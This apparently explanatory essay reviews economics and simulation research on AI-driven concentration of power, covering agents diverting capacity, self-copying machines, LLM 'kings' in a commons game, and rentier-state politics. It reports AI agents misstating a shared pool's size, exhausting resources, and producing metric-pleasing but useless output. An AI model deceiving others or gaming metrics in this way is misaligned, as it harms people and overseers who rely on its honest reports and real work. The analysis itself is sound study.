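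| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster, relative to no diversion | Expected output after allowing for disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% | 16% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% | 1% |

If agents base their next expectation on the diversion they have just seen, small errors die out around the first and last equilibria but grow around the middle one. The economy would then settle at 3% or 87%, depending on what agents expected at the start.

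It could also be hard to get back from the bad equilibrium, the one with high diversion. In this example the agent gives its score a weight of 0.023. The bad equilibrium is the only one if the weight is above about 0.027, and an equilibrium with no diversion is the only one if it is below about 0.017. If the weight rose above 0.027 and then returned to 0.023, the economy would stay in the bad equilibrium as long as agents kept expecting what they last saw.

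However, Pinter chose extreme values for this example to illustrate the mechanism. The disaster destroys 99% of output, and its probability reaches 39% when agents divert just a tenth of capacity. With the central values that Pinter obtained from AI models, only the low-diversion equilibrium remains. In that equilibrium, agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, the chance of disaster is 0.1% to 1.3%, and the feedback from shared risk raises diversion by at most about an eighth of a percentage point.

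Language models' estimates of how much language models will divert are weak evidence, and the low diversion was largely an input they supplied, not a prediction of the equilibrium model. Some of their adverse scenarios were much worse, with a 68% or 83% chance of disaster, though still with a single equilibrium. Pinter could produce three equilibria by combining values from within one response's ranges, but no language model had proposed that combination.

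A disaster can also weaken the conditions that led to it. In a multi-period version of the model, a loss of 20% of income leaves people with less to invest, so AI capacity is 20% lower in the next period. With useful capacity scarcer, agents divert 7.5% of it instead of 10%, and the chance of another disaster falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. The risk rises again as investment rebuilds AI capacity.

### One controller for many firms

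So far every agent has been too small to affect wages or the overall risk. Now suppose that a common controller directs the agents of a share α of all firms. Pinter shows that it weighs the extra profit from useful capacity, compared with a small agent, by

1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ,

where ℓ and γ measure how strongly output depends on labour and useful capacity, a is the useful capacity per firm, and e is the proportional fall in expected retained profits for each extra unit diverted.

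The term ℓα reflects wages. A large controller realises that if its firms do less useful work, wages fall and all its firms save money, so diversion costs it less than it would cost a small agent. The last term reflects risk. A large controller bears more of the extra risk that its own diversion creates, which makes it more careful.

Either effect can be larger. With illustrative values from Pinter's paper and no shared risk, moving from many small agents to one controller raises diversion from 33% to 49% of capacity. With a shared risk of a disaster that destroys half of income, the same change lowers diversion from 38% to 24%. This assumes the disaster has about a 10% chance of happening when agents divert a tenth of capacity.

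A single controller is therefore safer than many independent agents when it would suffer from the damage it causes. A controller whose goals would survive the disaster, or that could shield its firms from it, would have the same wage motive but not the same reason to be cautious. Even a controller that would suffer from the damage can choose 49%, and people have to rely on it preferring 24%.

### Too much capacity, or too little

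The same agents can lead firms to install too much capacity. Each investor takes wages and the shared risk as given. When all investors expand, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any one investor expected. That diversion raises the risk of disaster, which leads agents to divert even more. In Pinter's one-sector example, each firm installs 1 unit of capacity, but people would be best off if each installed 0.86.

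A charge on capacity could correct this, but with two sectors it matters which one pays. Suppose people want both software and devices, and AI agents divert 61% of capacity in software and 0.25% in devices. If device makers install more capacity, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so agents in that sector return some of their capacity to useful work. Expanding the device sector therefore reduces total diversion, even though agents there divert a little more.

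Pinter calculates the effect of a charge equal to 10% of the average cost of installing one more unit. A charge on software benefits people as much as a 0.078% rise in consumption. A charge on devices harms them as much as a 0.032% fall, because it shrinks the device sector, which was limiting the software sector. Charging both is equivalent to a 0.047% rise in consumption.

These effects are tiny, and whether they are positive or negative depends on the parameters. Among 27 combinations of how strongly the two sectors' agents valued their scores, a small expansion of the device sector helped in 25, and a small charge on both sectors helped in all 27. There is no longer a case for sparing the device sector if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. A regulator who cannot tell the sectors apart would do better with the common charge.

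Spending more on checking the agents isn't automatically better. If all firms do it, useful production and wages rise, which reduces the profit from useful work and offsets some of the gain. But in Pinter's one-sector model, if firms start from the spending they would choose on their own, moving a little money from extra capacity to checking makes people better off.

### Machines that make machines

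Pinter keeps the agents' goals fixed, but Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, let them change through copying errors and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Each machine in their model uses electricity to produce goods. Its software, which is copied into every new machine it makes, determines how much of the output becomes new machines and how much people can consume. Machines last one period, so in an efficient economy each makes exactly one replacement and the rest of its output goes to people.

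Suppose that H machines together produce 10√H units of output, and that replacing each machine takes one unit. With 25 machines, output is 50 units. Replacing the machines takes 25, and people consume the other 25, which is the most they can consume with any number of machines. With 100 machines, output doubles to 100 units, but replacing the machines takes all of it and leaves people nothing to consume.

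An error could push the economy down this path by creating a variant that makes slightly more than one copy of itself. If buyers can read the software perfectly, markets can prevent this, because the price of the variants falls to zero, firms stop giving them enough electricity to multiply, and they die out.

With imperfect information, buyers see only a noisy reading of how many copies the seller's machine made. Suppose the errors in this reading become steadily rarer as they get larger and never exceed 0.1. A normal machine makes one copy, so only a reading above 1.1 proves that a machine is a variant. A variant that makes 1.01 copies produces such a reading 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers destroy all its offspring whenever this happens, the variant multiplies about 140-fold in a thousand generations. A variant with half the excess is caught a quarter as often. A variant with a small enough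 excess can therefore always spread, however accurate the readings are, and the only stable equilibrium is one where people consume nothing.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Machines copy their own software onto everything they build, and people cannot modify it.
- Electricity is in fixed supply. People decide how much each machine gets and can unplug it, but they cannot recognise the ones they ought to unplug.
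- Buyers judge a machine by a single reading and treat any reading a normal machine could give as normal.
- Very large reading errors are vanishingly rare.

The last two matter more than they seem to. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the variant with 1.01 copies 5% of the time, five times its advantage, and the proof would fail. Buyers who kept records of a whole line of machines would also eventually notice that it averaged 1.01 copies. The theorem is a warning about markets where buyers judge each product on its own, and applies less to markets where sellers have long reputations.

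No single agent plans this, and the variants don't coordinate. Their software need not have the goal of dominating. Whether the variants count as one agent depends on whether copies with the same goal count as one.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a reason selection could instead favour AI systems that help people. Copies that share software and data centres can all fail together, and they may then need people to restore them. If people restore the ones that helped them, a line of AI systems that spends some resources on people grows more slowly between failures but survives them, so in the long run it can outgrow a line that spends everything on itself.

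This advantage requires AI systems to remain dependent on people, and people to know which systems helped them. In the model by Ely and Szentes, machines also depend on people, for electricity, but people can't tell the machines apart. The two models are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Lo and Zhao also find that careful restoration may not last, because everyone benefits when someone makes the effort to identify helpful systems, and people who skip that effort do better than those who make it. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline once AI systems can grow without people.

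### Output that nobody has checked

If production can double while people's consumption disappears, total output is a misleading measure of an economy's health. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a version of this problem that doesn't involve self-copying machines. They argue that the cost of getting AI to do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking the work falls slowly because checking takes human time and experience. This gap leads to what they call a resource leak, in which agents use real resources to produce output that scores well on firms' metrics but fails to do what people wanted.

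Firms may allow the leak even when they know about it. Suppose checking a task costs $10, and one unchecked task in ten fails, costing the firm $20 and other people $200. Skipping the check saves the firm $10 at an expected cost of $2, so the firm skips it. But the expected cost to everyone, including the firm, is $22, so checking would have been worthwhile.

Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage of people who can check AI's work to get worse. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, which AI is taking over, and experts who write down what they know help train the AI that replaces them. Using AI to check AI is unreliable because similar systems tend to make the same errors. The worst outcome they foresee is a "Hollow Economy" with enormous measured output and little real benefit to people.

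The leak would matter for centralisation because it takes resources away from people even if no agent holds a large share. It would also hide centralisation, since an agent that kept a growing part of the economy's computing power for its own purposes could still report excellent results. But the argument assumes that checking will continue to take a lot of work. Where a computer can verify the answer, as in mathematics with formal proofs, checking now takes little work too.

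### A town run by 100 AI agents

In Pinter's model, wages move at once to the level where everyone has a job. A simulation suggests that AI agents might change wages very little. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language-model agents in a simulated copy of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The program tracked every rupee as the agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to one another. Some agents owned businesses and could set prices and pay wages.

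Regmi and colleagues then compared two-week runs with few tourists and with twelve times as many arriving.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Wages as a share of revenue | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

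Workers got almost none of the extra money, and the small rise in wages could have been due to chance. Prices hardly moved either. Owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus, however many tourists came.

The agents seem mostly to have left things as they were. In a typical run, they used the price-setting tool about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions. Greed does not explain this well, because an owner who wanted more profit from a rush of tourists would have raised prices. The agents were equally passive with gifts. When 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, they still held 96.7% of it almost two weeks later, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

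If businesses run by AI agents behaved like this, a boom would enrich their owners by default, and wages could neither spread the gains nor restrain agents in the way Pinter describes. But the result may not hold for other systems, because the main runs used one fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B. Replacing it with another model changed every economic outcome measured, and median wealth fell by 23%. Regmi and colleagues also did not test whether simply reminding owners that they could raise wages would have been enough to make them do so.

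In a separate 26-week run with a normal number of tourists, the town became slightly more equal, with the Gini coefficient of wealth falling from 0.674 to 0.643. The agents' wealth ranks also changed more than the short runs had suggested. The correlation between starting and final ranks was 0.96 after two weeks but 0.75 after 26. This was only one run, and at the end the richest tenth still held 51% of the wealth. The simulation didn't test whether one agent could take over the town, and its agents were unlikely to try because they rarely changed their prices.

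A stronger agent could also end up with fewer customers than its abilities suggest. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu et al., 2026) models agents that can buy from one another or make things for themselves, with a fixed amount of money in circulation. If two agents spend all their money with each other, each holds half the money in the long run, but if the second makes its own goods while the first keeps buying from it, the second ends up with all the money. Buying from the first agent is therefore worthwhile for the second only if a dollar spent on the first agent's products brings at least twice the benefit of a dollar spent on its own. In some cases with three or more agents, the weaker ones buy nothing from a much more capable seller.

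Real economies create money and new goods, so the factor of two shouldn't be taken literally. The escape also requires that customers can produce things for themselves. If the stronger agent owns the chips and electricity needed to do that, customers have to keep buying from it.

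## How a dominant user can exhaust a shared resource

Many groundwater basins, fisheries and pastures, unlike chips and power stations, have no owner who can refuse to sell, or have so many users that nobody can keep the others out. Such a stock is called a common-pool resource, and whatever one user takes leaves less for everyone. An efficiency-seeking agent has a reason to take more than is good for the group, because it keeps everything it takes and bears only part of the loss. For example, a data centre that pumps an extra thousand litres from a deep well gets all the water, while the whole district shares the drop in the water table.

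The ecologist Garrett Hardin predicted in 1968 that users would keep overusing a shared resource until they had ruined it, an outcome he called the tragedy of the commons. *Appropriating the Commons* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002) describes how Elinor Ostrom's field studies, published in 1990, challenged that prediction with many cases of people governing a shared resource themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let households send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. Successful groups typically made their own rules, watched one another, and punished rule-breakers lightly at first and more heavily if they persisted.

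Mutual restraint works best among users of roughly equal standing. If a villager overgrazes a shared pasture, the neighbours can do the same next summer, but a user who is safe from retaliation has less reason to hold back. In the repeated games studied in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, cooperation declined as power became more unequal. Inequality doesn't always ruin a commons, though. Upstream farmers can take irrigation water before it reaches anyone else, yet Ostrom and Roy Gardner showed in 1993 that farmers can run such systems well, partly because those upstream need their neighbours' labour to maintain the canals. An agent whose own machines can do the work might not have this reason to share.

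### Moving last, with no limit

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses a simulation called SovSim to test how AI agents behave when one of them has more power over a shared pool of money. Four agents take money from the pool, in multiples of $3, over twelve rounds. The pool starts at $120, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses permanently. In each round, three "peasants" choose first and can take at most $30 each. A "king" then sees what they took and can take any part of the rest.

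Each agent's payoff in a round is

z/3 + R/4,

where z is the amount it took and R is what all four left in the pool. Taking one more dollar therefore pays the taker 33 cents, but it also lowers R by a dollar, which costs each agent 25 cents. The taker comes out 8 cents ahead in that round. The group loses a whole dollar of shared return and gets only 33 cents back.

Suppose the three peasants take $15 each and leave $75.

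| The king takes | King's payoff this round | Left in the pool | Pool next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $18.75 | $75 | $120 |
| $15 | $20.00 | $60 | $120 |
| $30 | $21.25 | $45 | $90 |
| $66 | $24.25 | $9 | $0 |
| $75 | $25.00 | $0 | $0 |

The pool recovers completely if the king takes $15, but taking $66 destroys it and gains the king only $4.25. Under the peasants' $30 limit, the king could have shrunk the pool but not emptied it in one round.

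### What eleven language models did

Borah tested eleven models, running each one five times in each of four versions of the game. In the first version, all four agents were equals and chose at the same time. The second had a "boss", who moved last but could take no more than $30. The third had a king. In the fourth, the king also announced the size of the pool before the peasants chose, and could lie about it. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

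| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
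| All models (of 55) | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

Compared with the game among equals, the survival rate fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. Moving last was enough to reduce survival for some models, but removing the limit reduced it more. The difference was clearest with GPT-5. Its boss took about $30 in every round and its workers about $9 each, and the pool remained stable because the total was just under the $60 it could replace. Without the limit, the pool lasted an average of 3.8 rounds.

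In the six models that Borah examined most closely, kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of these models understated it, which gave the peasants a reason to take less and leave more for the king. Lying made the payoffs more unequal, but the pool didn't collapse detectably sooner than it did with an honest king.

Across the eleven models, the pool tended to survive fewer rounds when the leader took a larger share of what remained (a correlation of −0.86). This follows partly from the rules, since a pool can't last if the last user empties it. The leader also isn't always the main cause of collapse. In the first round with a king, o4-mini's king took $28.80, while its peasants took an average of $27 each. This model also had trouble sustaining the pool when all users were equal.

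The word "king" might have prompted the models to act like tyrants, so Borah repeated the game for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with neutral names such as "Agent D" and got nearly the same results. The small number of independent runs is a bigger weakness. Borah set the models to choose their most probable answer each time, so the five runs in some sets were almost identical and provide much less evidence than five independent trials would. With more random answers, GPT-4o's pool survived under a king in four runs out of five instead of all five.

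### Human kings

Borah took the rules from an experiment with people. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) had groups of four students play a single round for real money. A group could earn from $40, if its members emptied the pool, to $120, if they left it alone. Groups with a boss earned about as much as groups of equals, but groups with a king earned significantly less. The peasants contributed by taking more than players in groups of equals did, perhaps because the king could take whatever they left.

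The average peasant took $16.59, so a typical king found about $70 in the pool. Cox and colleagues report that kings took $18.16, but the graph this number comes from plots $30 minus the king's take. The kings therefore took about $48, which is $18.16 more than the $30 limit for everyone else. That left about $22 in the pool and implies group earnings of about $55.

Borah treats $18.16 as the human king's whole take. On that basis, Borah concludes that GPT-4o, whose king took $17.40 in the first round, came closest to human behaviour, and that smaller models took three to four times as much as people. Measured against the $48 that the human kings took in total, four of the six models took less than people did, while Llama-3.3-70B took about 25% more and GPT-4o-mini about 50% more. The comparison still isn't quite fair to the students, because they had no later rounds to protect.

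However, *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) found that unequal power lowered the group's earnings even when people played repeatedly, especially in games where players took from a common pool.

The students' kings took much less when the money had first belonged to the other players. In a paired game with the same possible payoffs, everyone started with private money and could pay some into a shared fund. Kings took an average of $0.63 from that fund, compared with $18.16 on the same scale from the common pool. People may feel freer to take from a stock that nobody contributed to, which would put groundwater at more risk than a fund built from members' payments.

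### Elites who live off a shared stock

SovSim's pool refills by itself. In many societies, people have to work to refill the stock that everyone lives on, and a dominant group can then cause a collapse by taking too much from the workers, even if nature could recover. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, model this by adding wealth and inequality to the equations that biologists use for predators and prey. HANDY follows four quantities over time:

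- **Commoners (c):** dc/dt = (β₁ − α₁)c, where β₁ is their birth rate and α₁ their death rate.
- **Elites (e):** de/dt = (β₂ − α₂)e, with their own birth and death rates.
- **Nature (y):** dy/dt = γy(λ − y) − δcy. The first term is regrowth, which stops when nature reaches its full size λ. The second is depletion by commoners.
- **Wealth (w):** dw/dt = δcy − consumption by commoners − consumption by elites.

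In a model of a society divided into commoners and elites, only the commoners work, so only they deplete nature. The elites draw on the wealth that the commoners produce. While wealth stays above a threshold that depends on the size of the population, each commoner consumes a subsistence amount and each elite consumes κ times as much. Below the threshold, everyone's consumption shrinks in the same proportion. Commoners then go hungry at once, but elites don't until wealth has fallen to 1/κ of the threshold, which is a further fall of 90% if κ is 10.

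The difference also lets the elites multiply. Suppose both groups have a birth rate of 3% a year, and the death rate rises steadily from 1% with enough food to 7% with none. The commoners' numbers hold steady when they get two thirds of the food they need. The elites still have enough, so their death rate stays at 1% and their numbers grow by 2% a year. Each new member of the elite draws on the same wealth, which eventually leaves too little for the commoners to live on.

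*Minimal Models of Human-Nature Interaction* (Motesharrei, 2014) shows a model run with the inequality factor, κ, at 100 in which society seems to have reached an equilibrium until a tiny elite grows large enough to bring it down. Nature recovers afterwards, but the population does not. With κ at 10, the modelled society can reach a lasting equilibrium if elites have a lower birth rate than commoners. Even a society with no elites collapses in the model if it depletes nature fast enough.

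Later studies differ on how much inequality contributes to collapse. *Biophysical modeling of human and nature interactions* adds capital and non-renewable resources to HANDY, and identifies a high rate of extraction as the ultimate cause of collapse. *Analysis and Simulations of the HANDY Model* (Shillor and Ali Kadhim, 2023) also separates renewable from non-renewable resources, and allows people to move between the classes, which the original model does not.

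A more basic objection is that HANDY assumes much of what makes its elites harmful. They never work, and each keeps taking κ times as much as a commoner, whatever happens to everyone else. The four equations include no prices that rise with scarcity, no inventions and no revolts. Motesharrei and colleagues call the model a framework for "thought experiments" and say they didn't intend it to describe individual cases, though they also claim in the abstract that it agrees with the historical record. The model is useful for showing how some people can go hungry before others, but it can't show whether real elites would ignore that warning.

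### Would a leader that sees the collapse coming stop?

The elites in the HANDY model have no foresight, but the online essay *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* argues that foresight wouldn't help. It imagines a society of equally brilliant artificial minds, none of them greedy, that share a finite supply of computing power and learn from one another. One gets slightly ahead and uses its lead to extend it. It knows that crowding out the others will eventually ruin what it depends on, but it can make the harm fall on them first or delay it beyond the period it cares about. The essay concludes that "not stopping is the rational move", and adds that a cap on computing power would only shift the contest to something else, such as data.

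SovSim's rules give the king a strong incentive to conserve, though the argument is right that intelligence doesn't remove an incentive. If the peasants keep taking $15 each, the king can take $25 once or $20 in every round. By taking $15 for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth, it would earn $245. GPT-4o's kings did roughly this, holding back for eleven rounds and then taking about $75. One king's stated reason was that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month.

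With seven models, the king never kept the pool going for all twelve rounds. The collapse ended the king's own income too, so the king wasn't just shifting the loss onto others. GPT-4o-mini's kings earned about $25 of a possible $245. Ignorance doesn't explain this well either, because in a separate test of six models, including GPT-4o-mini, each chose the sustainable plan over immediate maximum extraction in at least 92% of questions. SovSim therefore offers little support for the essay's explanation and raises a different worry, that an AI agent may exhaust a resource even when conserving it would pay better.

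The essay's explanation applies to a leader that can escape the consequences. Suppose the game has no fixed end, the king values a dollar in the next round at d dollars now, and it can earn v a round elsewhere after a collapse. Conserving is better if

20/(1 − d) > 25 + dv/(1 − d).

If the king can earn nothing elsewhere, it should conserve whenever d is above 0.2, so it needn't be very patient. If d is 0.9, it should conserve unless it can earn more than about $19.40 a round elsewhere, which is nearly as much as the pool pays. A fishing fleet that can strip one coast and move to the next may be able to earn that much, but a single agent that depends on one river basin can't.

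A king that expects to lose its position values later rounds less, just as an impatient one does. With d at 0.9 and no income elsewhere, it should empty the pool once its chance of remaining king for another round falls below about 22%. A fixed end date can be just as harmful, as GPT-4o's last round shows. Similarly, the holder of a ten-year pumping licence has little reason to protect the water table beyond the end of the licence.

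These thresholds are low because SovSim's pool can double in a single round. Most natural stocks regrow far more slowly, and an owner can sometimes make more money by selling off a slow-growing stock than by preserving it. Suppose a forest holds $100 of timber and grows by 3% a year, while other investments earn 5%. Cutting only the growth earns $3 a year. Felling everything and investing the $100 earns $5 a year, so even a patient and completely secure owner would make more money by destroying the forest. The mathematician Colin Clark made this argument about whales in 1973. The argument is weaker if timber becomes more expensive as forests disappear, or if the owner values the forest for more than timber.

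The problem would be worse in an economy where machines build machines. If an agent could double its capital every year, almost no forest, fishery or aquifer would regrow fast enough to match that return. An agent that cared only about growth would convert these resources into capital as quickly as it could, unless their prices rose about as fast as its capital or it needed them later and had no substitute.

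Where the stock grows fast enough, a sole owner has a better reason to conserve than a king. If one agent held all four places in SovSim, taking another dollar would still earn it 33 cents but would cost it the whole dollar of shared return, so it would take nothing from the pool. More generally, an agent entitled to more than a third of the shared return loses money by taking more, even in a single round. The king is dangerous because it can take everything but receives only a quarter of the return on what it leaves. Centralisation can therefore protect a stock if the leader's stake in it grows with the leader's power to take from it. Pinter's common controller is more careful when it bears the damage itself for much the same reason.

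Other users may gain nothing when a sole owner protects a resource from exhaustion. The sole owner of an aquifer could keep it full indefinitely and still pump each year's entire inflow to its own data centres, leaving the farmers above the aquifer without water.

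## How concentration changes politics, and whether it brings conflict or order

Farmers who have lost their groundwater to a single owner can still petition the government, vote, strike or riot. Their gains depend largely on how much the owner and the government would lose by ignoring them.

### What people can withhold

Suppose a ruler has an income of 100 a year, of which 80 comes from taxing citizens' work. The citizens want schools that cost 30 a year, and they threaten a strike that would stop half of their work. Refusing would cost the ruler 40, so the ruler pays for the schools. Now suppose machines raise the ruler's income to 400, of which only 20 comes from citizens' work. The same strike would cost the ruler 10, so the ruler refuses. The schools would take 7.5% of the ruler's income instead of 30%, but the ruler no longer has a selfish reason to pay for them.

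Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. For example, a ruler would build schools without the pressure of a strike if they raised enough tax revenue. Automation removes the taxes and profits that come from people's work. It can also weaken people's influence over who governs, but it doesn't have to end it, because voters can dismiss a government that has no use for their labour.

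People's leverage also depends on how much would stop if they walked out, which can be far more than their share of income. If only a few technicians can run the power stations, the ruler could lose all 400 if they walked out. They lose this leverage once somebody else can do the job. In 1981 the American government was able to dismiss more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers because supervisors and military controllers could keep much of the traffic moving.

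Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and as mass armies replaced the chariots, power spread and economic inequality fell. If the best army consists of machines that only one agent can afford, power could become concentrated again and inequality could rise.

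Industrial workers could disrupt both production and public order. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in arguing that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent unrest. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites extended the vote because nobody would have believed a promise to share wealth that elites could break once the unrest ended. Carvalho notes that competition among elites may also have contributed. Under either explanation, an agent that needs no workers and has no rivals has less reason to share wealth or power.

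### States that live on oil

A rentier state, which gets much of its income from selling a resource such as oil, is the nearest thing to a government that doesn't need its people's work. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

The pattern has large exceptions. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

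Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion, and a ruler who fears another one has a reason to build clinics even if healthy citizens bring in no extra revenue. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a state with advanced AI. Such a state could detect a revolt early and put it down with cheap drones, and a ruler who had shared wealth for fear of revolt could then stop.

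Norway did well without a threat of revolt. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in early 2025, or more than $300,000 per person, and the country ranks near the top in human development. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a capable civil service. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already highly democratic did not.

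Drago and Laine suggest tracking where states get their revenue to see whether AI is having the same effect as oil. Judging by their figures, this indicator seems weak on its own. Norway, one of the richest countries in the world, gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the five poorest, gets about a third from mining. Institutions must therefore matter a great deal. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, including its citizens' work, so its success doesn't show that good institutions would survive if the state stopped needing that work.

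Resource wealth can also give people something to fight over. *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* argues that oil raises the risk of civil war, probably because oil states tend to be weak for their level of income and because oil makes control of the state a tempting prize. In a standard model of such contests, n equal factions compete, and each faction's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If the prize is worth V, they spend V(n − 1)/n in total. Two factions would spend 50 fighting over a prize worth 100, and 200 fighting over one worth 400. A dominant AI system that obeyed whoever held the password would be a prize of this kind.

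### Why AI might weaken people more than oil does

Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, and even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and staff its army, but AI keeps improving and could eventually do all of that work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence this way without any AI system seizing power or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

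People have explicit influence through voting and choosing what to buy, and implicit influence because they are needed. A government can't treat people too badly if it recruits its police and soldiers from among them, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing police and soldiers with machines that obey orders would remove both restraints. This could happen without any official intending it, as each ministry replaces some staff with cheaper, faster machines and each state worries that others will do so first. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out the laws.

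Carvalho describes a more concentrated version, in which a few AI companies backed by the American or Chinese government absorb much of the world economy. Workers then lose the power to strike, and the companies gain a similar power. If one supplier's systems produced 380 of the ruler's 400, the supplier could threaten a loss 38 times as large as striking citizens could. It could use this power against foreign governments or firms it disliked. Income tax revenue would also shrink just as more people needed support, so the government would have to bargain with the AI sector for money.

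Some evidence suggests that technology can help governments suppress protest. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems and that the purchases reduced unrest. We can't infer from this whether a government could ignore a whole population that had turned against it.

Carvalho presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and also considers a future in which advanced AI is cheap to develop and run anywhere. In that case, no supplier could coerce anyone by cutting off access. But workers could still lose their leverage, because employers with cheap AI would not need them, however many suppliers there were. Centralisation makes the problem worse mainly by removing alternatives. People can look for another landlord, bank or government if theirs treats them badly,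 unless the same agent controls them all.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while some essential work still required people, those people would have the same leverage as the power-station technicians, and they might use it on behalf of everyone else or only for themselves.

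Pensioners are a second difficulty for the argument. Most of them no longer work, yet rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else, partly because pensioners vote. A defender of the argument could reply that today's workers support pensions because they expect to grow old, and that the state still needs those workers. Both explanations are probably partly right. Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions change slowly, and claim only that incentives tend to outweigh them in the long run.

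### Local opposition to data centres

Residents of some American towns have resisted the AI industry by opposing new data centres near their homes. They commonly complain about higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These residents have leverage even though few of them could work for the companies. A data centre needs land, water and a grid connection in a particular place, and the people who live there can withhold their consent. Their leverage is limited, though, because a developer can try another town if one refuses. It would be greater if suitable sites were scarce or if many towns acted together.

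Such opposition also restricts the building of data centres but not their ownership. If it makes new ones harder to build, companies that already own many could end up with a larger share of computing power than they otherwise would. Voters who want cleaner air may therefore need different measures from those who want less concentration.

AI agents could change such campaigns too. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, expect that a rich organisation could use large numbers of agents to flood a public consultation with submissions, and that widely available agents could help residents draft proposals and run campaigns. Which effect is larger would depend on how unequal the two sides' agents were in number and quality.

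### Inequality and the erosion of democracy

Elected leaders now threaten democracy more often than generals do. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) studied 92 countries between 1995 and 2020 to find what such cases have in common. They counted a democracy as eroding when its government was weakening checks from courts and legislatures as well as checks from voters, journalists and civic groups. They found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries.

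Income inequality was one of the strongest predictors. In their simplest model, each rise of 0.01 in the Gini coefficient goes with about a 7% increase in the odds that a country is eroding in a given year. The predicted probability is 4% at Sweden's Gini coefficient of 0.264, 8.4% at the American level of 0.384, and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. (These are not yearly chances of erosion starting, since the average period of erosion lasted nine years and each of those years counts.)

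The association held across more than 100 versions of the analysis, including ones that compared each country only with itself at other times. Rau and Stokes think erosion is unlikely to cause the inequality, and some leaders who eroded democracy from the left, such as Evo Morales in Bolivia, made incomes more equal. Something else that changed along with inequality could still explain part of the result, and 22 is a small number of countries.

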